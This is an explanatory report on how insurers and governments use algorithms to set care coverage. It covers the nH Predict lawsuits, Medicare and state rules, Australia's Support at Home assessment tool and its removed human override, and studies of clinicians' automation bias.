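The next major step is class certification, when the court decides whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the certification motion and a target of December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. In September, Elkins asked both sides to propose new dates, so the timetable may slip.

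### The case against Humana

The Humana plaintiffs make similar allegations about the same tool. Humana responded that its "augmented intelligence" always keeps a "human in the loop" and that only physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). This response covers who approves a denial, but not what the physician reads first or how often physicians disagree with the tool.

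In her August 2025 *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings of the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let much of the case against Humana continue. Tunheim thought that all the claims against UnitedHealth were really about denied benefits, and then excused the plaintiffs from finishing their appeals. Jennings instead held that the contract claims against Humana were about the process the members had paid for. They did not have to show that any denial was wrong to prove that Humana had promised an individual assessment and not provided one, so they did not need to finish the appeals on those claims.

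The contract claims against Humana can therefore cover everyone who bought a plan, including people who never asked for post-acute care. On this theory, a healthy member who paid for human review has already received less than he paid for. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have to prove that nH Predict caused denials for the members they represent, which is harder.

Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that claims of fraud and unjust enrichment against Humana also survived. Tunheim had dismissed the unjust enrichment claim against UnitedHealth because it depended on which medical bills the company owed. The filings listed in Georgetown Law's *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* up to July 2026 are mostly timetables and status reports, and include no ruling on whether Humana's physicians or nH Predict made the decisions.

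### What a "90% error rate" can show

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* bases this figure on an allegation that more than 90% of denials were reversed on appeal. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it, and UnitedHealth denies it.

Even if the 90% reversal rate is right, it covers only denials that someone appealed. The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800, and the appeals can't show how many of those were wrong.

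The table shows how much depends on them. It counts the 180 reversals as errors and the 20 denials upheld on appeal as correct.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 100,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10,160 | 10% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 50% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 90% |
| All | 99,980 | almost 100% |

All five rows are consistent with the same 200 appeals. The overall rate is 90% only if the patients who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did. People probably appeal more often when the denial is plainly wrong, which would put the overall rate below 90%. But patients who are very ill or have no family to help may give up on strong cases, which would push the rate up.

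The 0.2% is doubtful too. The plaintiffs took it from a brief by KFF, a health research group, on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which mostly cover people under 65. In Medicare Advantage, KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of denied prior authorisation requests in 2023 and won at least partly in about 82% of those appeals. For every 100,000 denials, that is about 12,000 appeals and 9,800 full or partial reversals, which is stronger evidence against insurers' first decisions than 180 reversals would be. But these figures cover every kind of service and every insurer, with or without nH Predict, and they don't show whether the 88,000 denials that nobody appealed were correct.

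A reversal doesn't always prove that the insurer's first decision was wrong. The doctor may have sent notes that the insurer did not have the first time. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the later stages to avoid a ruling. If so, some reversals reflect legal tactics rather than the merits of the case, which weakens the plaintiffs' statistic as evidence of error.

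The error rate for denials does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, because the tool also makes predictions for patients who keep their coverage. Independent clinicians could estimate how many denials are wrong by reviewing a random sample, including denials that patients never appealed. With 400 cases, the estimate would normally be within about five percentage points of the true rate. To find out what the tool contributed, the clinicians would also need to know what it predicted for each patient and whether anyone acted on the prediction.

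### What Medicare requires before coverage ends

Tighter CMS rules for Medicare Advantage took effect in January 2024. Under 42 CFR 422.101, an insurer must apply Medicare's own coverage criteria, and may add internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. Internal criteria must be public and based on current evidence. To decide whether care is medically necessary, the insurer must also consider the patient's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. A predicted length of stay is not one of Medicare's criteria for nursing facility care.

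A second regulation, 42 CFR 422.566, requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must have expertise suited to the service and know Medicare's coverage criteria, but need not share the treating doctor's specialty.

In February 2024, CMS sent insurers written answers to questions about how this rule applies to algorithms. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end her post-acute care based on that prediction alone. Before it sends the notice, it must reassess her and find that she no longer meets the criteria. CMS added that an insurer breaks the rule if it decides coverage with software that uses a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, notes and doctor's recommendations.

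This directly addresses the alleged use of nH Predict. If Mrs Baird's insurer ended her coverage on day 14 because similar patients had left by then, it would be breaking the rules even if the prediction was accurate for most of them. But it could lawfully use the prediction to schedule a review for day 13, reassess her that day and then end her coverage. Someone outside the company would find it hard to tell a genuine reassessment from one whose outcome was already decided.

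The rules cover the facts and expertise a reviewer needs. They omit two other conditions for a meaningful review, because they set no minimum time for it and do not stop an insurer from judging staff by how closely they follow a prediction. CMS can fine an insurer, stop it from enrolling new members or end its contract. Patients have less power, since Tunheim's ruling lets them sue over what the insurer promised but not over whether its decision was reasonable.

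Most of the denials in the UnitedHealth case also came before these changes. The named plaintiffs' claims run from 2022 to March 2024, so only the last few months fall under the new wording.

### Two days to appeal

Medicare has a faster appeal process for patients about to lose coverage in a nursing facility. The facility must give the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before payment ends. The patient can then appeal to the Quality Improvement Organization until noon on the day before payment ends. The insurer has to show that ending coverage is correct, and the reviewers normally decide within a day of getting the information they need.

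A fast appeal process helps a patient who may lose her bed, but only if she can act at once. The first notice mainly gives her the date coverage ends and her appeal rights. According to UnitedHealth Group, she gets a detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if she appeals. She therefore has to challenge the decision before she knows the reasons for it. If Mrs Baird got her notice on a Wednesday for coverage ending on Friday, she would have until noon on Thursday to understand it and ring the reviewers, and her husband could not do this for her.

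A patient who loses her appeal may owe the facility for every day she stayed after the date on the notice. If she wins, the insurer can review her case again and issue a new notice. Some repeat reviews are reasonable, because a patient who still needed care on day 14 may no longer need it by day 24. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth issued new notices immediately after patients won and kept doing so until they gave up, which UnitedHealth denies.

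CMS has made appeals somewhat easier. Since January 2025, a patient who misses the deadline can still appeal to the independent reviewers instead of going back to her insurer. She also keeps her right to appeal if she leaves the facility. Before the change, patients who went home because they feared the bill lost that right.

### Newer federal rules and the WISeR pilot

In late 2024 CMS proposed adding specific AI safeguards to the Medicare Advantage regulations. It left them out of the final rule in April 2025 but said it might return to the subject. CMS's February 2024 answers explain the existing regulations but don't have the force of a regulation.

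From 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers must decide ordinary prior authorisation requests within seven days, give a specific reason for each refusal and publish their approval, denial and appeal figures once a year. The figures will make insurers easier to compare, but each insurer reports totals for all services combined, so thousands of approved scans could mask a high denial rate for nursing facilities. The totals also will not show how often an insurer cuts a stay short after approving it.

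CMS has brought AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorisation in the past. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's criteria.

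WISeR does not cover nursing facility stays, so it would not affect Mrs Baird's rehabilitation. But it repeats a conflict of interest found in private insurance. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so the clinician who is supposed to correct the software works for a business that earns more when she refuses a request. CMS can audit the companies' decisions, and the quality of those audits will matter more than the requirement for a clinician's approval.

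### What California and Arizona require

States have passed their own laws on insurers' use of AI. California's SB 1120 and Arizona's HB 2175 both require a human decision, but SB 1120 regulates the software in much more detail.

| | California SB 1120 | Arizona HB 2175 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who must decide | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial individually |
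| On what information | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and her individual circumstances | The medical director's independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Limits on software | May not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or rely only on group data | No detailed rules for the software itself |
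| Penalty | Fines by the state regulator; a health plan's wilful violation can be a crime | No specific penalty, so enforcement rests on the insurance regulator's general powers |

SB 1120 also requires insurers to let the state inspect their tools and to review the tools' performance periodically. An inspector could compare predictions with denials across thousands of patients, which no single patient could do in an appeal. An advantage of Arizona's approach is that it is hard to evade by relabelling software, because a medical director also breaks the rule by merely following a points table or a nurse's recommendation.

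Other states set different limits. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", while Nebraska forbids only using AI as the sole basis for one. In practice, an insurer whose physician looks briefly at a prediction and agrees with it could claim to comply in Nebraska, because the physician's opinion was also a basis for the decision. In Texas, the insurer would have to argue that the prediction played no part.

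These laws are unlikely to help members of Medicare Advantage plans. Tunheim held that federal standards override state laws on how such plans make coverage decisions, even when the two do not conflict, and his reasoning would also apply to SB 1120 and HB 2175. The state laws matter mainly to people with other private insurance. They also took effect after the denials in the UnitedHealth case.

### Would the rules have stopped the alleged conduct?

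If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and if the CMS, California and Arizona rules had all applied to their plans, an insurer that ended payment on the predicted day without anyone examining the patient's condition would have broken all three. CMS requires a new assessment, California does not let software deny care, and Arizona requires the medical director to review the case individually.

If a physician signed each denial after a quick look, the result is less certain. Arizona's law is the clearest, because a medical director who always adopts the prediction is not using the independent judgement it requires. California requires the physician to review and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, and CMS requires the insurer to take it into account. A physician could formally meet both requirements by opening the notes and accepting the software's prediction. In all three systems,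 the regulator would need evidence of what the physician did with the case.

The biggest gap in the rules is that they may not cover the alleged 1% target. All three sets of rules concentrate on the person who denies coverage, but according to UnitedHealth, coordinators decide when to review a patient and whether to refer the case to that person. If managers judged coordinators on how closely stays matched the prediction, the coordinators would have a reason to review early and refer often. The medical director could then assess every case honestly and still deny coverage to more patients, because more cases would arrive sooner. California's ban on software that supplants a provider's judgement might cover this, though a regulator would have to interpret it very broadly to apply it to a coordinator's performance review.

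CMS could adopt a simpler rule that forbids insurers to pay, rank or discipline employees according to how closely patients' stays match predicted lengths. Insurers could still use forecasts to plan care and judge staff on whether independent reviewers uphold their decisions. Mrs Baird's coordinator could then give her another week because her husband can't help her on the stairs, without having to cut days from other patients' stays.

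## Australia's home-care algorithm, whose results assessors cannot change

In Australia, the assessors who work out how much government-funded home care an older person needs cannot change the software's result in either direction, whereas UnitedHealth's coordinators can keep paying for a patient after the date that nH Predict forecast. The Australian assessors are trained, interview the person and complete the whole assessment. Software then sets the person's funding and place in the queue, and an official called an assessment delegate issues a matching decision. A real review requires, among other things, the authority to reach a different result. Neither the assessor nor the delegate has that authority, so the outcome is an automated decision however carefully the assessor works.

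### From an interview to a funding level

The scheme, called Support at Home, started on 1 November 2025 along with a new Aged Care Act. The assessor fills in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. It includes 11 standard, validated tests for problems such as poor mobility, incontinence, depression and memory loss, and the assessor uses only those that apply.

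A classification algorithm then works through three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law:

1. What the person can do for herself.
2. How well her present help meets her needs.
3. "Compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

A person assessed for home care may be found ineligible, qualify for a separate programme of basic help, or be placed in one of eight Support at Home levels. The lowest level is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

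The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm", which is fixed and does not learn. A department official explained in an October 2025 email that the third layer consists of regression equations, which add up weighted factors. The weights stay the same until the department changes them, so any mistake in a weight affects everyone who gives the answers it applies to.

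Assessors use their judgement when answering the assessment questions. Suppose Mrs Baird lives in Australia and is home with her repaired hip. Whether her needs count as met depends partly on whether the assessor treats her husband as a source of help, and a good assessor would quickly see that he is not. But if the algorithm gives little weight to the care she provides for him, the assessor cannot change the result to get her more money. The assessor can still draw up a support plan and approve some services within the limits of that result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*.

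An assessor who disagrees with the result cannot change it, but she could change the answers used to produce it. She might record that Mrs Baird needs help to dress when Mrs Baird only needs extra time. The department would then have consistent records that hid the disagreement, whereas an override with a written reason would have shown it. The temptation to do this is obvious, but how often it happens is unknown.

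The expert article in the Hindustan Times also criticises how the algorithm was built. Ideally, its developers would have assessed many people, recorded the care they received, and checked which amounts of care led to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need, and experts can disagree about this.

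Some of the instruments' errors will cancel each other out when the tool combines them, and few people need all 11 instruments, so the article's claim that the error rates compound is too simple. But a small error near the boundary between two levels can put a person one level out, which changes their funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected to keep the final say. HelloCare (2026) reports that Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped to design the tool, regards the version the government introduced as a betrayal of the group's intentions. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that senators learned at a hearing that the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the launch, to remove the override.

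The released papers show how the department told assessors about the limits on overriding outcomes. On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, it issued a new edition of the assessment manual. Assessors could now override the outcome only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life or restorative care. They were not to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. Officials also prepared talking points for phone calls to the organisations that employ assessors, and a list of likely questions. One was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. The answer was no, although assessors should consider using culturally appropriate instruments.

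The override function stayed in the software, and assessors still had to give a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor its use and raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers through contract management, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An assessor could recommend a nursing home against the algorithm's result but could not raise the level of home support by one. Doubts about assessors' competence don't easily explain this arrangement, because a move to a nursing home is usually the bigger decision.

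In talking points for assessors' employers, the department explained the ban on overrides by saying that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 fixed the criteria for each level and left no room for a different one. Senator Paul Scarr disputed this on 11 March 2026, arguing that section 81-10 does not mention overrides and that the ban came from a user guide (Scarr 2026, *Senate Speech*). Scarr sat on the committee that examined the rules and said that nobody had told it about such a ban. Both points can be true, because a rule that prescribes the result prevents overrides even if it does not mention them. But members of parliament could easily have read the criteria without realising that they removed the assessor's discretion.

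The papers also include a review of the tool's trial data by the consultancy Taylor Fry. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial in 2023 and hired Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for building a classification system. Taylor Fry wrote that it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without setting the funding, an approach it called prudent for a new classification system.

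Taylor Fry also found that assessors had used some instruments very little. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale, and the same was true of both incontinence scales. Assessors also made very little use of the memory and thinking tests in the first half of the trial. The firm thought the numbers for depression and incontinence were small probably because few participants met the criteria for those tests. Even so, the small numbers give developers less information about people with these problems, whose needs are often complicated.

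In October 2025 the department drafted an answer to the question of how anyone would know the algorithm was correct once assessors could not use their judgement. The answer began with the 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry's caution means that the trial alone could not justify removing the override. It does not prove that nobody tested the final version, because the department had collected much more data by October 2025.

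### What the Ombudsman found

On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal departments, reported that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Anderson agreed that assessors have no authority under current law to replace the algorithms' decisions. That supports the department's legal position over Scarr's, but it also means that new guidance alone cannot restore the override.

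Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports Anderson's finding that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own rules and might still misunderstand them. If that is right, removing the assessor's authority may have been partly a drafting accident, although the evidence about the 2024–25 budget suggests that the government chose to do it.

Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not find out how answers became results. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model", since independent experts could examine it if the department let them. Both descriptions can be true, because the method is simple enough to explain but the department had not published all of it, and the rules left out the equations for the third layer. The department released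 information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson approved of this step, but could not yet tell whether specialists outside the department would be able to recalculate a person's result from what it had published.

That test matters because of Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. A royal commission into the scheme recommended plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a way to seek review, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind them. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had followed neither recommendation.

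UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* also reports that the department had not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. This weakens the case for relying on the formula, because an unqualified assessor may enter poor answers that it cannot correct. It also weakens the case for letting assessors overrule the formula, since an unqualified one would be a poor choice to do so.

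The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Orange City Life reports Anderson's view that many outcomes were inappropriate, but that is not an error rate. The investigation provides strong evidence that the department could not justify its confidence in the tool, but much weaker evidence about how many people got too little care.

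### What the complaints can show

The Ombudsman announced the investigation in April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). During the investigation, the expert article in the Hindustan Times reported that about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment since the scheme began. Applicants have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens said in July that going through the process again takes at least 90 days.

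Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for 541 requests around the middle of 2026:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. As with the appeals against UnitedHealth, this rate can't be applied to people who never complained. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret because some people may have got a better result through a new assessment, and others may have given up.

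The changed decisions do not necessarily show faults in the algorithm either. Reviewers have to apply the same criteria, so many of their changes probably came from correcting or adding answers. That would fit the department's view, reported in The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, that poor results come from what assessors enter. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had "missed the point". Ryan is right about the cases that matter most here, in which the assessor stands by every answer and still thinks the level is wrong, because correcting the form can't help the people being assessed.

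The provider association Ageing Australia said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Its members are paid to deliver care, so they have a financial interest in higher care levels, but they also see whether people get enough care.

One complaint to the Ombudsman was about priority rather than funding. The family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs learned that she would wait ten to eleven months for help, according to Social Mag. Her needs could easily be greater by then. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. With so many people waiting, even a correct funding level may be of little use to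 someone with the wrong priority.

### The government's case for one set of rules

The government argues that giving assessors discretion was unfair. Senator Nita Green made its case on 2 July 2026, in a debate transcribed in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). Green said that under the previous scheme, people with very similar needs got different amounts of help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of packages nationally were at level 4, then the highest level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions.

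Allman-Payne replied that this did not prove unfairness, because the people in those places might have had greater needs. That is a fair objection to Green's figures, and the department could answer it by comparing people with similar assessments in different places. If their levels still varied widely, the likely reason would be the assessors or their local practices. Professionals often disagree about discharge, so it would be surprising if assessors agreed perfectly.

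The general case for consistent tools is also stronger than the Senate's critics allowed, because formulas have often matched or beaten professionals at prediction. But researchers could check those predictions against what later happened. If this algorithm reproduces experts' estimates of need, and nobody has checked whether people did well on the care it allocated, its consistency doesn't show that its judgements are right.

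The department's reply to the Ombudsman cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had covered earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokesperson, told the Senate that the department had confirmed in June that the 2023 trial never tested the algorithm itself, and that all testing was internal. The 200,000 assessments could still be useful evidence, especially if they recorded where assessors had disagreed with the tool and why.

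The government's other reason is cost. According to Green, the department estimated that the override bill would add five months to waiting times and have significant costs. Green did not tell the Senate how many overrides the estimate assumed, or how many of them would be mistaken. Within a fixed budget, though, raising some people's funding does make others wait. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose A$30 million pays for 1,000 people at an average of A$30,000 each. If assessors move 200 of them up a level, at an extra A$10,000 each, the total rises to A$32 million. Keeping to the original budget would mean about 60 people had to wait.

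That is a good reason to refuse the overrides if the 200 did not need the extra help, because the assessors would then be taking care from people in the queue. If the 200 did need it, the government was funding care for the 60 by giving the 200 too little. Allman-Payne took the government's warning about costs as evidence that the tool was designed to save money. The warning does suggest that the department expects assessors to raise levels more often than they lower them, but such overrides would cost more whether or not they were correct.

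Green also pointed to A$4 billion of care money that was unspent in people's accounts when the new Act began. Some people may have had packages larger than they needed, but others may have been unable to find a care worker. Underspending has continued under the new scheme. Head Topics reports that a member of parliament put it at A$1.4 billion for the last financial year, and that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' lack of capacity. The two sums measure different things, but both suggest that money can go unspent whoever sets the levels.

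### Who should be able to change a result

The Senate passed the override bill on 2 July 2026 against the government's opposition. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Rae promised the same day that the government would develop its own way to oversee contested results. On 18 August the Senate passed a motion calling on the government to abolish the tool, according to The Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). The motion does not bind the government. The bill would if the House of Representatives also passed it, but a campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

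There are now three proposals for who could change a result:

| | Senate bill | Ombudsman's recommendation | Government's review route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could change it | The assessor | The assessment delegate | The System Governor, who heads the department, after a referral |
| When | The assessor's professional judgement is that it is wrong | It is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | Exceptional circumstances that the tool does not fully capture |
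| Position in December 2026 | Passed by the Senate only | "Noted" by the department | Expected to start in January 2027 |

The bill would do most for the person being assessed, because an assessor who has met her could correct the result at once. It would also require each decision notice to explain how the assessor and the algorithm contributed, and would let people assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a fresh assessment. Its weakness is that, as Green described it, neither the tool nor any other requirement in the rules could limit the assessor's discretion. A government might then struggle to impose even a modest limit, such as requiring a colleague's agreement before an assessor raises someone by more than one level.

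The Ombudsman's version gives the delegate stated grounds for changing a result, which makes overrides easier to audit. But the delegate may never have met the applicant and would depend on the assessor's account, so the file would need to include the assessor's reasons as well as the answers.

The government's route is the narrowest. If Mrs Baird's assessor thought her level was too low, the assessor would have to refer the case to the department and wait. The case might not qualify, because an 82-year-old whose husband also needs care is not exceptional. Such a route suits rare conditions that the tool's designers did not foresee, but it works badly for common errors, which the department should correct in the algorithm itself. Anderson doubted that the route would be enough, and UA.News reports the recommendation that assessors be able to correct clinically wrong results themselves.

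The Senate committee examining Support at Home also called for a law change to let clinicians override the algorithms, one of 19 recommendations in its interim report of November 2026. The committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027, and its Labor members are reserving their views for the final report. In the first half of 2027, the government expects to publish an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority. The reviewers could settle much of the dispute by having clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then checking how those people fare on the care they get.

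### The Arkansas case

The US state of Arkansas made a similar change in 2016. Nurses had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of help at home disabled and older people on Medicaid would get. The state replaced this with an algorithm that used the answers to a nurse's assessment to sort people into groups with set hours. Some people lost many hours of help a week even though their condition had not improved, and several sued.

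In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the agency from using the algorithm to cut the claimants' hours. A lower court struck down the rule the following year. The claimants won because the agency had not given the public proper notice of the new method, as state law required, not because the courts held that a nurse must be able to overrule an algorithm.

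An Australian claimant would find that argument harder to use, because the government put the criteria for each funding level into rules that a parliamentary committee examined. Scarr's complaint that nobody told the committee about the override ban is closest to the Arkansas claim, but Anderson's reading of the law counts against it. Even a win on procedure may not restore professional discretion, since Arkansas introduced another standardised way of setting hours in 2019.

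## Whether reviewers catch the software's errors

A reviewer's power to overrule software protects people only if the reviewer can tell when the software is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied this ability in doctors, by giving them wrong advice and counting how many follow it. There is also evidence from real cases in social work. Staff at an American child-welfare hotline saw wrong risk scores because of a software fault, and British social workers have found invented statements in notes that AI drafted for them.

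### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by sending a patient to a nursing facility he doesn't need. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the software raised no alarm, for example by not asking about Mrs Baird's husband because the software predicted "home".

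Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. People who have seen software make mistakes may stop using it, even when they have good evidence that it is more accurate than they are. This can harm patients as much as automation bias does, because staff ignore correct warnings.

A reviewer's overall accuracy does not show whether she accepts too many wrong predictions or rejects too many correct ones. If a tool is right about 90 patients in every 100, a case manager who accepts every prediction gets 90 right. Another who corrects 8 of the 10 errors but wrongly rejects 8 correct predictions also gets 90 right. Telling both to be more sceptical might help the first but would probably make the second worse.

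To separate the two faults, researchers need many recommendations they know to be wrong. They usually create them by altering some of the software's advice, then compare doctors who received the altered advice with doctors who received correct advice or none. The comparison with no advice is particularly useful because a doctor who gets bad advice also misses out on good advice, so she may do worse than a colleague who got correct advice even if she wasn't misled.

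According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis and similar tasks, where there is a fact to find. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly concerned forecasts of what people will do. A discharge decision involves both facts and forecasts, such as whether Mrs Baird's husband can help her today and whether she will fall next month. Hospitals should therefore expect to see both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

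### Doctors who received planted errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to the review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

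| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. A real product that was wrong 12 times in 40 would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures are a poor guide to how often wrong suggestions mislead reviewers in practice. The ten correct suggestions at the start are more realistic, because staff usually learn to trust a tool by watching it get ordinary cases right.

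A larger study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), also measured how accurate clinicians were without AI. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

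The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Mrs Baird, at 82, would have got that prediction whatever her X-ray looked like. Clinicians did worse with such a model than with no AI, so the bad advice must have misled some of them.

More recent trials have used language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half of the doctors,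 the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given error-free AI recommendations for six patients scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors for three of the six scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three patients without errors, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

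The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from help that the second group never received, rather than from harm done by the errors. Jabbour's study is better evidence that wrong advice is worse than none, while the trial in Pakistan is better evidence that doctors can still be misled by it after a training course.

### When the tool makes its own mistakes

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a tool makes by itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the tool's answers unaltered, including its errors. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They could then change their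 answers.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors had recorded a first answer, so Chanda and colleagues could count how often they ignored good advice and how often they gave up a correct answer. In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right. The doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of these and failed to in 61. In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the doctors gave up their correct answer in 17. The doctors made each mistake in about 35% of the cases where it was possible, but ignoring good advice led to more wrong answers because CORA was usually right.

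CORA alone was right on about 86% of the questions from which the researchers drew their sample, so a doctor who copied all its answers would probably have beaten the average doctor who used her judgement. That comparison suits an exam, where doctor and software read the same few lines, but on a ward the case manager may know something that the software doesn't.

Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some doctors had help from an AI system called PreA. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it. A program used to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than guessing, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but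 weaker evidence that the doctors would have noticed a serious error. They could have written similar notes if PreA's assessments were mostly accurate and contained little they would not have found out themselves.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies have used written cases. A case manager would discover Mr Baird's dementia by asking him another question, but a doctor reading a written case can't question the patient. She also has no other patients waiting. Reviewers could therefore do worse or better in these studies than they do at work.

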